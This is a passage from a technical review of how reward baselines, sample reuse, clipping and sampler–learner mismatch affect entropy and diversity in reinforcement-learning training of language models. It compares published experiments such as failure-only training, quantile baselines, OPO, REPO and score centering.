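where R is the reward. This token-weighted average is the net advantage. If half of the responses succeed with 1,000 tokens each and the other half fail with 3,000, rewards of 0 and 1 give a batch mean of 0.5 but a net advantage of −0.25. Counted by tokens, the mean reward is only 0.25, so the baseline is too high by 0.25.

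To test the effect, they continued training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from a single checkpoint in two ways for about 150 updates. The model solved mathematics problems using a Python tool.

| | Reward | Average length in tokens | Responses cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 0.430 | 2,573 | 18.8% |
| Each response counts equally | 0.477 | 2,518 | 17.2% |
| Each token counts equally | 0.403 | 3,947 | 45.3% |

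Both cases used the same baseline formula, so the difference comes from how responses were weighted. Counting every token equally led to longer and longer responses, almost half of which hit the length limit.

### Short delays and importance ratios

In the main experiments by Hu and colleagues, samples were only about four to eight updates old. The method weights each token by its importance ratio, counts every response equally, and discards responses whose token probabilities have changed too much since sampling. With this setup, a baseline equal to the batch mean was stable for 6,000 updates on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and for 1,450 updates on one with 30 billion. An average offset of zero therefore does not destabilize training by itself, even though it made Llama 8B collapse within about 2,000 updates when samples were much older and were not weighted by importance ratios.

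These corrections mattered even when delays were short. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, removing both the ratios and the filter for outdated responses while keeping the same baseline reduced the success rate after 40 updates from 81.0% to 35.0% in familiar settings and from 77.6% to 27.6% in new ones.

Hu and colleagues also compared the batch mean with the group mean on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same loss and the same 1,460 problems. The batch-mean run used one response to each of 128 prompts per update, and the group-mean run used four responses to each of 32 prompts. Over 30 evaluations on AIME problems, accuracy averaged 0.43 percentage points higher with the batch mean, but over the last seven it averaged 0.22 points higher with the group mean. Accuracy typically changed by about 0.8 points from one checkpoint to the next, so neither difference is good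 evidence that one baseline is better.

This is close to a direct test of the baseline, although the number of prompts per update also changed. The result suggests that positive offsets on hard prompts and negative ones on easy prompts do little harm to accuracy when they average out. The training problems had initial success rates between 20% and 80%, which limited how large these offsets could be at the start.

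In another experiment, they removed the updates from failed responses. With rewards of 0 and 1, this has the same effect as lowering the baseline all the way to zero, apart from the scale of the update. After 700 updates on the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 9.8% of the problems on average over three benchmarks, compared with 36.2% with the batch-mean baseline. It had also stopped using the Python tool, while the model trained with the batch-mean baseline called it 3.3 times per response.

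A very low baseline can fail badly on slightly stale data. With the batch mean as the baseline, the training reward was about 0.43 by update 900, so a baseline of zero was low by roughly that amount. With rewards of 1 and −1, this would be an offset of about −0.86, outside the range that Arnal and colleagues tried.

With short delays and importance ratios, training is also close to on-policy, so the loss of tool use may be a case of committal behaviour. But a low baseline isn't the only possible cause, because in the same study a model trained with GRPO, which uses a group-mean baseline, stopped using the tool within about 200 updates. It still reached 30.3% accuracy after 600 updates. The reported accuracies are averages over 32 answers per problem, so they don't measure how often a new training run would fail in the same way.

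A model trained on stale data can also collapse while its entropy rises. When Hu and colleagues discarded individual outdated tokens instead of whole responses, a 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed by update 1,237. Its entropy rose from 0.37 to 5.6 as its output became far less predictable, while its training reward fell from 0.18 to 0.01 because almost none of that output was correct.

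## Language-model experiments with fresh samples and altered baselines

When a model trains only on responses it has just generated, the baseline does not change the average update. But researchers who changed the baseline in such training report large differences in diversity. In most of their experiments, they update the model several times on each batch before generating new responses, so only the first update is exactly on-policy. The differences could therefore come from sampling noise, the later updates, or other details of the algorithm.

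### Training on successes or failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared the two extremes by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. One run updated the model only on its correct responses, which corresponds to a baseline of 0 when rewards are 0 and 1. The other updated it only on its incorrect responses, which corresponds to a baseline of 1. They then drew 256 answers to each test problem.

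| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

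Both runs raised pass@1 by similar amounts, but only the success-only run lost coverage at large k. The gaps at pass@256 on AIME and AMC are three problems each. The 5.7-point gap on MATH is much harder to attribute to chance. Test-set entropy stayed close to the base model's when training on failures only, dropped quickly when training on successes only, and fell more gradually with GRPO and PPO.

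The contrast was sharper on Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with thinking mode switched off. Failure-only training brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches in thinking mode. Success-only training did not improve the model and lowered its pass@k on MATH and AMC.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for entropy. Training only on tokens with an advantage of zero or more produced the most severe entropy collapse of the methods it compared, while training only on tokens with an advantage of zero or less kept entropy high.

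### The two average updates are equal

Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt, which is the sum of π(y) over all correct responses. Success-only training maximises p. Failure-only training minimises the total probability of the wrong responses, which is 1 − p. Since

−∇(1 − p) = ∇p

the two have the same expected on-policy gradient on every prompt. This follows from the loss functions that Zhu and colleagues write down, and it holds for any differentiable policy, including a full language model.

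Zhu and colleagues explain their results token by token. Raising the probability of a token from a correct response lowers the probability of every other token, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. Lowering the probability of a token from an incorrect response shifts that probability to the other tokens in proportion to how likely they already are. Both descriptions are right for a single draw, but the effects average out over many draws, as they did for V = 0 and V = 1 in the opening example. The explanation therefore can't account for the difference between the runs unless something prevents this averaging.

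Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps failures at full weight and gives successes a weight of 0.1. By the same calculation, this is equivalent, apart from the step size, to a baseline of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. On MATH, it reached 76.6% pass@1, the best in the table, and 96.7% pass@256, nearly as high as the base model's.

Splitting a group-mean update by the sign of the advantage gives a positive half with expected gradient (1 − p)∇p and a negative half with expected gradient p∇p, where p is the probability of success on the prompt. The two gradients point in the same direction on each prompt, but the positive half puts more weight on hard prompts and the negative half on easy ones.

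### What could produce the difference

Suppose a model gives each of two correct answers 45% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. With one logit per answer, a step size of α and a baseline of V, drawing a correct answer changes the log-ratio of the two correct answers by α(1 − V) in favour of the one drawn, and drawing the wrong answer leaves it unchanged. At nearly every draw, the log-ratio therefore takes a random step of size α when V = 0, a step a tenth as large when V is the mean reward of 0.9, and no step when V = 1. Once the two answers differ in probability, the average update favours the more common one by the same amount at every baseline. Training only on successes (V = 0) can thus create an imbalance by chance that later updates amplify. This is the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues described, and it predicts the direction that Zhu and colleagues observed.

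Zhu and colleagues generated responses to 1,024 prompts at a time and used mini-batches of 256, which gives four updates per batch if 256 is the number of prompts. From the second update on, the samples come from a slightly older version of the model, and clipping takes effect. The success-only run can only reach the upper clipping limit, and the failure-only run can only reach the lower one. Rare tokens reach either limit sooner because the same update changes their probability by a larger factor. As in the clipping experiment by Xi and colleagues, the upper limit therefore mostly restricts probability increases for rare tokens in correct responses, which lowers entropy, while the lower limit mostly restricts probability decreases for rare tokens in wrong responses, which keeps entropy up.

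The loss functions in Zhu and colleagues' appendix normalise for length by dividing each response's contribution by its number of tokens, T. Success-only training then maximises the sum of π(y)/T(y) over correct responses, and failure-only training minimises the same sum over wrong ones. These objectives differ by the average of 1/T over all responses, so success-only training pushes harder towards short responses, and the two are not equal even with exact on-policy sampling.

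Adam, an adaptive optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, and that estimate includes noise. Two gradients with equal averages but different noise therefore lead to different average steps.

Zhu and colleagues used no KL penalty in either run and turned off the usual normalisation of advantages, which would have reduced every advantage to zero. These choices can't explain the gap between success-only and failure-only training, but they do complicate the comparison with PPO and GRPO, which used a small KL penalty.

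A run with one update per batch would help separate the remaining explanations, because clipping has no effect when the policy hasn't changed since it generated the samples. Without such a run, the experiment shows that a high baseline can preserve diversity in a typical near-on-policy setup, but not why. The effect may also fade with longer training. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably when they trained only on failures for hundreds of updates, but not when they kept the successes at a weight of 0.1.

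### Quantile baselines

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changes only the baseline of existing algorithms. It replaces the mean of the group's rewards with their K-quantile, the smallest reward for which at least a fraction K of the group's rewards are at or below it.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a quantile can only be 0 or 1. A fraction 1 − p of the group has a reward of 0, so the baseline is 0 on hard prompts, where p ≤ 1 − K, and 1 on easy prompts, where p > 1 − K. At the default of K = 0.4, the boundary is a success rate of 60%. The table gives the advantages for two groups of eight, before the method divides them by the standard deviation as GRPO does.

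| Group of eight | Baseline | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, group mean | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Two correct, quantile | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Six correct, group mean | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Six correct, quantile | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The method trains only on successes for hard prompts and only on failures for easy ones. The baseline offset Δ is −p on hard prompts and 1 − p on easy ones. In the reported runs, about 80% of responses had an advantage of zero.

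Wu and colleagues describe this as a change in how much each prompt counts. GRPO weights each prompt by √(p(1 − p)), while their quantile method weights hard prompts by √(p/(1 − p)) and easy ones by √((1 − p)/p). But GRPO's weight multiplies the average gradient of log π over the successes minus the average over the failures, while the quantile method's weight multiplies only one of those two terms. On-policy, the average gradient is ∇p/p over the successes and −∇p/(1 − p) over the failures. Substituting these gives ∇p/√(p(1 − p)) in every case, so with large groups the expected on-policy update is again the same.

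Small groups change its size but not its direction. With eight responses and K = 0.4, a response gets zero advantage, whether right or wrong, if exactly four of the other seven are correct. This happens 29% of the time at a success rate of 60%.

#### Results

The main comparisons start from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and drops the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues also combined the quantile baseline with GSPO and with two methods by Cui and colleagues, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit updates from the tokens that contribute most to the covariance that lowers entropy. Each cell shows the score with the mean baseline, then with the quantile baseline.

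| Model and method | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@16 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 39.7 → 48.2 | 71.2 → 71.6 | 32.7 → 34.9 | 56.7 → 57.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Clip-Cov | 42.4 → 46.0 | 68.6 → 73.2 | 33.0 → 37.4 | 52.3 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, KL-Cov | 44.9 → 44.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 33.3 → 33.4 | 45.9 → 51.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GSPO | 43.8 → 47.5 | 67.9 → 71.7 | 31.2 → 32.5 | 46.6 → 48.0 |

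On AMC 2023, where most scores were already above 90%, the changes were small and GSPO got slightly worse. Overall, the quantile improved accuracy without a loss at k = 16, but that k is too small to show much about rare solutions.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, entropy under DAPO with the mean baseline surged within roughly the first 100 steps, and accuracy then levelled off. With the quantile baseline, entropy stayed moderate and accuracy kept rising. At K = 0.8, where the baseline is 1 for every prompt with a success rate above 20%, entropy and response length grew and training became volatile. At K = 0.2, where the baseline is 0 up to a success rate of 80%, entropy was low and accuracy improved little. A high baseline raised entropy here but lowered it in the runs by Arnal and colleagues, which used much older samples and no importance ratios.

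#### Does the mean baseline cause both collapse and explosion?

Wu and colleagues blame the mean baseline both when entropy falls too far and when it rises too far. They argue that a few high rewards can raise the mean enough to give competent responses a negative advantage. That can happen with graded rewards, but not with rewards of 0 and 1. The mean of a group with both correct and wrong responses lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every correct response has a positive advantage and every wrong one a negative advantage. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about the signs of the advantages.

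Their entropy theorem also has a problem. It states that, among baselines from 0 to 1, a baseline of 0 gives the lowest entropy after one small update and a baseline of 1 gives the highest. The proof applies the covariance formula to advantages that don't average to zero, so the predicted first-order difference disappears under exact on-policy sampling.

The experiments give better support for a narrower claim. Wu and colleagues tested two partial versions of the method:

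- One removes only the updates on failures for hard prompts. With the upper clipping limit at 1.28, where entropy tends to surge, it almost matched the full method.
- The other removes only the updates on successes for easy prompts. It was the better of the two with the limit at 1.2, where entropy tends to collapse.

This suggests that failures on hard prompts drive the surge and successes on easy prompts drive the collapse. However, each version keeps both kinds of update on one side of the boundary, which doubles the expected gradient there. The test therefore also changes the weight given to hard and easy prompts.

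The results also depend heavily on clipping, since the same mean baseline produced a surge with one clipping limit and a collapse with the other. If each batch gave only one update, every importance ratio would be exactly 1 and clipping would have no effect. Wu and colleagues, who split batches of 512 into mini-batches of 32, must therefore have reused some samples, and the cancellation proof doesn't apply to reused samples once clipping affects them.

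### Baselines designed to reduce variance

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, avoided this reuse. Their method, OPO, makes exactly one update per batch and uses a practical version of the minimum-variance baseline b\*. If the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and equally large, the squared norm of a response's gradient is proportional to its length, and b\* becomes a length-weighted average of the rewards:

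b = Σ Tᵢrᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i. This is the mean reward counted by tokens, so it makes the net advantage zero when every token counts equally, as in OPO's loss. It is below the group mean when failures are longer.

Hao and colleagues report that OPO produces more varied responses. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much the wording of a model's responses to the same question overlaps, so lower scores mean more variety. Two experiments show where the improvement comes from. The first compared GRPO with one and two updates per batch, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The second compared OPO with GRPO, both with one update per batch, starting from a fine-tuned model.

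| Experiment | Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | GRPO, two updates per batch | 74.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| Reuse | GRPO, one update per batch | 61.8 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| Baseline | GRPO, one update per batch | 66.7 | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| Baseline | OPO, one update per batch | 66.8 | 64.0 | 63.2 |

Almost all of the gain in variety comes from making a single update per batch. Changing the baseline made a difference of less than one point, and entropy was similar. This is expected from the cancellation proof when sampling noise has little effect.

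Pass@16 on AIME 2025 was higher with OPO, at 85.3% against 81.3%, but the difference is about one problem in 30. In the reuse experiment, one update produced more varied wording than two but a lower pass@16 on the same benchmark (62.7% against 66.7%), so more varied wording evidently doesn't guarantee better coverage.

OPO differs from GRPO in more than its baseline. GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which OPO does not. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that OPO also drops GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length. In a preliminary test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Hao and colleagues found higher entropy with the length-weighted baseline than with Reinforce++, which normalises rewards over the whole batch. That comparison also changes both the baseline and the normalisation.

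Shrinkage baselines, such as the mixture of prompt mean and batch mean by Zeng and colleagues, are also meant only to reduce variance. A standard choice for the weight on the prompt mean is w = τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ² is the variance of true success rates across prompts and s² is the sampling variance of one prompt's mean. If τ² = 0.05 and s² = 0.0125, w is 0.8. With a batch mean of 0.5, the baseline then averages 0.18 for a prompt with a 10% success rate (an offset of +0.08) and 0.82 for one with a 90% success rate (an offset of −0.08).

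These offsets are much smaller than those of the quantile baseline and have the opposite signs, because the quantile baseline is low on hard prompts and high on easy ones. At K = 0.4, the quantile baseline's offsets for the same two prompts are −0.1 and +0.1. At a success rate of 50%, its offset is −0.5, while shrinkage gives an offset of zero. Any effect of shrinkage on diversity should therefore be slight, and on-policy it could arise only through noise.

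### Advantages designed to preserve entropy

A baseline cannot depend on the sampled token. Dropping this restriction makes it possible to change the average update and so to control entropy directly. REPO, the method of Petrenko and colleagues, replaces the advantage A of each token a with

A − β · (log π(a) + H)

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. For β above zero, common tokens lose advantage and rare ones gain it. In the opening example, π = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so at β = 0.1 the advantage of A falls by 0.04 and that of C rises by 0.14. To first order, this adds 0.082β to the entropy at a step size of 1. Ordinary learning with A and C correct lowers the entropy by 0.057, so β would have to be about 0.7 to balance it. Petrenko and colleagues show that one version of REPO is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus to the objective. Their controller doubles or halves the strength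 of the term after each iteration, depending on whether entropy is below or above its starting value.

They trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which the model operates apps through code. The models lost nearly 90% of their entropy with GRPO and considerably less with RLOO, which uses the leave-one-out baseline and makes one update per batch. LOOP combines RLOO's leave-one-out advantages with GRPO's sample reuse and clipping, and its entropy behaved much like GRPO's even though their advantages differ slightly. Like the experiments by Hao and colleagues, these results suggest that reuse, rather than the baseline, is the main influence on entropy.

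Rounding also had a large effect on entropy. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, and Petrenko and colleagues prove that this biases importance ratios upwards. Tokens then hit the upper clipping limit too early and the lower one too late, which tends to lower entropy. When they computed the ratios at full precision and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, without changing the baseline, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

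Adding REPO to GRPO kept entropy steady and improved accuracy. It also helped models learn a second task. Models trained with GRPO on mathematics and then AppWorld, or in the reverse order, did poorly on the second task, whereas REPO-trained models continued to learn. These curves average three runs each. But plain RLOO with the better number format achieved the best AppWorld score, 79% on the normal test set with a 32-billion-parameter model, so explicit entropy control is not essential when every sample is fresh.

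Some entropy terms in the advantage do not have this effect. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term derived from the entropy at each position, and entropy still declined during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that an entropy-based advantage made entropy collapse worse. To the extent that such a term depends on the position but not on the chosen token, it acts as a change of baseline, which does not affect the average gradient in on-policy training.

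### Heavier failures and the limits of entropy

*Don't Let Gains FADE* keeps GRPO's weight on successes but divides its weight on failures by a constant δ. Setting δ = 1 gives a group-mean baseline, and any other value changes both the baseline and the size of the update. At a success rate of 30%, δ = 0.5 doubles the failure weight, which is equivalent to using a baseline of 0.46 with steps 1.3 times as large. Setting δ = 2 is equivalent to a baseline of 0.18 with steps 0.85 times as large.

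The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 32-billion-parameter code model on 25,000 programming problems, with PPO-style clipping. Entropy collapsed when failures were given less weight. When failures were given more weight, entropy stayed high, and reward and pass@1 rose quickly at first, but later reward declined, pass@100 fell and GRPO caught up. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar decline in long failure-only runs. A high baseline can therefore eventually reduce the range of problems a model solves, even while its entropy stays high.

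The paper traces the decline to the model's weights. In runs that penalized failures more heavily, the change in the output layer stayed close to rank one, meaning that training moved it essentially in a single direction. At 7 billion parameters, up to 90% of the total weight change was in this layer. The paper suggests this happens because failed responses differ from one another much more than correct ones do, so their individual effects cancel and leave a shared push against tokens that don't look like code. The theorems that assume separate logits do not cover this mechanism, because it depends on shared weights.

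The paper also attributes part of the change in entropy to the difference between the total weights on successes and failures. With exact on-policy sampling, that difference only shifts the advantage by a constant, which has no first-order effect, so clipping, sample reuse or noise must explain the measured effect. The proposed algorithm, FADE, adjusts the weights during training according to past entropy and success rates. On the 7-billion-parameter model, FADE reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting did.

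*Don't Let Gains FADE* found no correlation between entropy and pass@100, whereas Petrenko and colleagues found that models with more entropy over the whole of training were more accurate. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different measures and tasks, but they show that entropy is an unreliable substitute for pass@k.

### Does any experiment isolate the baseline?

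None of these experiments changes only the baseline under exact on-policy sampling. Wu and colleagues come closest to isolating the baseline, but they reuse samples with asymmetric clipping. Hao and colleagues' sampling is the closest to on-policy, but they also change how the algorithm scales advantages and weights long responses. Several groups have found consistent evidence, across several model sizes, that a high baseline preserves entropy in near-on-policy training, but the cause is unresolved.

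A cleaner test would train the same model with several fixed offsets from a leave-one-out baseline. It would use one update per batch, no division by the standard deviation or by response length, and the same numerical precision for generation and training. It would also repeat each run, measure pass@k at large k, and compare Adam with plain gradient steps. If high and low offsets still led to different diversity with plain steps, sampling noise would be the likely cause, as in the bandit experiments of Chung and colleagues. If diversity differed only with a second update per batch, sample reuse and clipping would be responsible.

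## Sampler mismatch: training runs and a survey of practice

Training with one update per batch is still off-policy if the sampler differs from the distribution that the learner differentiates. According to the sign law of Wang and colleagues, this mismatch determines whether a high baseline raises or lowers entropy. To test the law, they trained language models with one update per batch, varying only the baseline, and repeated the runs with exact sampling. Their preprint therefore comes close to the clean test that the earlier experiments on fresh samples lacked.

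### Where the mismatch comes from

The most visible cause of mismatch is a sampling setting that the learner doesn't apply, such as top-k, top-p or a low temperature. Sometimes nobody chose the setting for training, and the training system inherited it from the model's configuration file. The file that comes with Qwen3 models, for example, sets top-k to 20.

Numerical differences remain even when the settings match. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions can change the result. In a 4-bit number format, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2 (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*). An inference engine generates tokens one at a time, whereas the learner processes all the tokens of a response in parallel, so the two can add the same numbers in different orders. The gap widens if the sampler is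 quantised, meaning that it stores its numbers at lower precision to run faster.

Sampling from old weights is another cause of mismatch, especially in asynchronous systems. Marek and Ryabinin note that some coding tasks finish in minutes and others take days, so one batch can contain responses from several versions of the model.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) adds two causes that are easier to overlook. Converting a response to text and back can produce a different sequence of tokens, and filtering responses by their outcome changes which ones reach the learner.

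DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the model's training is partly off-policy. To stabilise training, it leaves out responses with negative advantages once the policy has moved too far from the distribution that generated them. This is an abrupt version of the tapering that Le Roux and colleagues proposed for failures.

### A constant shift inside a balanced group

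With a group-mean baseline, the advantages in every group sum to zero, so it may seem that no constant shift is left for the sign law to act on. But if the trainer averages the loss over tokens, the update shifts the whole group by its net advantage,

N = Σ LᵢAᵢ / Σ Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the length of response i and Aᵢ is its advantage. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens and the sampler generates four responses, one of which reaches the limit without giving an answer. If the trainer counts it as a failure, the mean reward is 0.5.

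| Response | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Tokens × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 1 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Correct | 700 | 1 | 0.5 | 350 |
| Wrong | 800 | 0 | −0.5 | −400 |
| Cut off | 2,000 | 0 | −0.5 | −1,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 2 | 0 | −800 |

The net advantage is −800/4,000, or −0.2. Only 30% of the group's tokens are in correct outputs, so a baseline of 0.5 is too high by 0.2. In this sense N is −Δ, where Δ is the baseline offset. With a group-mean baseline, N is negative whenever failures are longer than successes.

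### Masking and failing

A response that runs out of tokens might have reached a correct answer with more of them, so many developers prefer to mask it, leaving it out of the loss. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, a masked response still enters the baseline with a reward of zero. The baseline in the example stays at 0.5, but the last row's product of −1,000 is dropped. The remaining products sum to 200 over 2,000 tokens, so N is +0.1. The baseline is now too low, although the model produced the same four responses.

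In general, masking n of G responses gives

N = Cov(r, L)/mean(L) + (n/G) · mean(r)

where the covariance and both means cover only the remaining responses. The last term is never negative for rewards of 0 and 1. In the example, the two terms are −0.07 and +0.17. If the trainer dropped the masked response before computing the baseline, only the −0.07 would remain, so the order of two lines of code can change the sign.

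Under a truncated sampler, counting long responses as failures should therefore raise entropy, and masking them should usually lower it. Some recipes combine the two. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), for example, sets the advantage of an over-length response to zero only under certain conditions, including that its ending isn't repetitive.

Giving every response the same total weight, whatever its length, also changes N. The net advantage is then zero if the trainer counts long responses as failures, but stays positive if it masks them, because the masked responses still lower the baseline.

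### What shifting the baseline did to entropy

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on MATH problems for 15 steps, with 16 groups of eight responses per step and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. About 30% of the responses reached the limit. The truncated sampler applied top-k with k = 20 and then top-p with p = 0.95. Before each update, Wang and colleagues measured the policy's next-token entropy on a fixed set of responses to 64 held-out problems. The entropy started at about 0.3 nats.

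They compared masking, failing, and failing with the length-weighted baseline from OPO. That baseline is 0.3 in the example and makes N zero. The table gives the average change in entropy per step, in thousandths of a nat.

| Sampler | Masked (N ≈ +0.30) | Failed, length-weighted (N = 0) | Failed (N ≈ −0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | −9.4 | +2.4 | +11.9 |
| Exact | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | −13.5 | +4.3 | +20.3 |
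| Temperature 1.2 | +21.5 | −6.6 | −11.6 |

The three rules rank in the order that the sign law predicts, and the order reverses at temperature 1.2, where the sampler is flatter than the policy. The reversal appeared in all three runs at that temperature. With exact sampling, the choice of rule made almost no difference. Each row averages three runs with different random seeds, except the row for temperature 0.7, which averages two.

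Masking long responses and failing them differ in more than the baseline. To isolate the baseline's effect, Wang and colleagues started from the rule that fails long responses and added a constant to the advantages of each group. They tried seven values of the constant, with three runs each. Under truncated sampling, the entropy slope changed linearly with N, by −106.8 ± 0.7 thousandths of a nat per step per unit of N. Raising the baseline by 0.1 therefore adds about 0.011 nats of entropy per step. Under exact sampling, the change was +1.1 ± 2.7 in the same units, indistinguishable from zero.

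The exact-sampling result may also help explain why failure-only training preserved entropy in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues trained the 2B model for five updates, once with every advantage set to +1 and once with every advantage set to −1. The final entropies differed by about 0.16 nats under truncation but only 0.002 under exact sampling. Sampling noise, which drives the bandit results of Chung and colleagues, therefore had almost no effect over five updates, though it could still build up over hundreds.

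Under exact sampling, the masking and failing rules still gave similar slopes when each batch was reused for four clipped updates. Under truncation, the same reuse made the difference between their slopes about seven times as large. Zhu and colleagues compared much larger shifts over longer runs, so reuse may still explain part of their result.

The size of the effect is harder to predict than its direction. The dose-response line predicts a slope of about −29 for masking, but the measured slope was −9.4. Masking removes the responses with the largest sharpness gaps, and Adam's scaling weakens the effect of large shifts. A version of the drift that accounts for the measured gaps correlated at 0.97 with the entropy slopes of 35 runs under 13 rules. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, masking and failing differed in the predicted direction in both runs, but by only about an eighth as much as on Qwen3.5-2B.

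### Why importance ratios left 98% of the drift

Importance ratios cannot restore the tokens that truncation excludes, so they only multiply the baseline's effect by the total probability of the kept tokens. This probability averaged 0.99 in the 2B runs, so in theory about 99% of the effect should remain. Wang and colleagues found that 98% of the difference between masking and failing remained with exact token-level ratios, and 103% with ratios inside a clipped objective.

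By default, the inference engine vLLM returns probabilities from before truncation. If the learner's probabilities match them, every ratio is 1 and the correction has no effect.

Wang and colleagues also cite a test by contributors to TRL, Hugging Face's training library, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. Entropy near the end was 3.63 nats with truncated sampling and importance ratios, compared with 0.69 without top-p truncation. These were single runs, but they came from a different group.

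Importance ratios correct for old weights better than for truncation, because an older model can still produce every token. In a small simulation by Wang and colleagues, clipped ratios removed the effect of delays of up to 32 steps but not the effect of truncation.

### Correcting the learner

A direct remedy is to make the learner compute probabilities over the same tokens as the sampler. The learner replaces log π(y) with log π(y) − log π(S), where S is the set of tokens the sampler keeps and π(S) is their total probability. Wang and colleagues call this support renormalisation.

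In the opening example, top-2 sampling from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) draws A two thirds of the time and B one third. With a constant advantage of 1 and a step size of 1, the updates are:

| Draw | Uncorrected | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) | (0.33, −0.33, 0) |
| B | (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) | (−0.67, 0.67, 0) |
| Average | (0.07, 0.03, −0.10) | (0, 0, 0) |

Without the correction, C's logit falls even though the sampler never produced C. The correction ensures that a constant advantage has no effect on average, as in exact on-policy training. In the 2B runs, renormalising the learner shrank the difference between masking and failing to 4% of its original size and reversed its sign. The equivalent correction for a temperature mismatch is to divide the learner's logits by the sampling temperature.

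The learner needs the set of tokens the sampler kept. It can store the sampler's list, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does, or apply the same filter to its own logits. NVIDIA's documentation for *nemo rl.algorithms.logits sampling utils* describes such a filter, which processes tokens in chunks because a 152,000-entry vocabulary can exhaust memory.

#### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin propose a more general correction. The score of a token is the gradient of its log-probability. At a given prefix (the prompt and the response so far), the average update splits into

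E_μ[r · s] = E_μ[r] · s̄ + Cov_μ(r, s)

where s is the score of the sampled token and s̄ is the mean score under the sampler μ. They call the product on the right the drift and the covariance the signal. The drift depends on the rewards only through their mean, so it contains no information about which token was better. Score centering subtracts s̄ from every score, which removes the drift at every prefix. Under truncation, this gives exactly the same update as support renormalisation, but it also works when the sampler differs for other reasons.

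A group mean doesn't remove the drift, because it balances the advantages over a whole group, not at each prefix. A baseline equal to the expected reward at each prefix would remove it on average, but that requires an accurate value model for partial responses. With score centering, a constant baseline changes the noise in the update but not its average, as in the standard theory.

Computing s̄ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Storing these probabilities for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most probable tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the learner's distribution. In their tests, this worked as well as the exact version and added less than 1% to the running time.

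They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with increasingly coarse quantisation of the sampler. With mild quantisation, the uncorrected update reached 58% training accuracy, so no correction was needed. With the coarsest quantisation, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%. The score centering result is an average of four runs and the truncated importance sampling result an average of three, while most of the others come from single runs. They deliberately made the mismatch severe, as a proxy for long training with a milder one.

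#### When a low baseline is the unstable choice

In a smaller experiment, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on number puzzles with different treatments of rewards, using a small perturbation to make the sampler's weights differ from the learner's. When the sampler never changed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, which fits the off-policy theorems. When the sampler received the learner's new weights plus the perturbation after every step, using no baseline was the least stable choice and using the group mean was the most stable.

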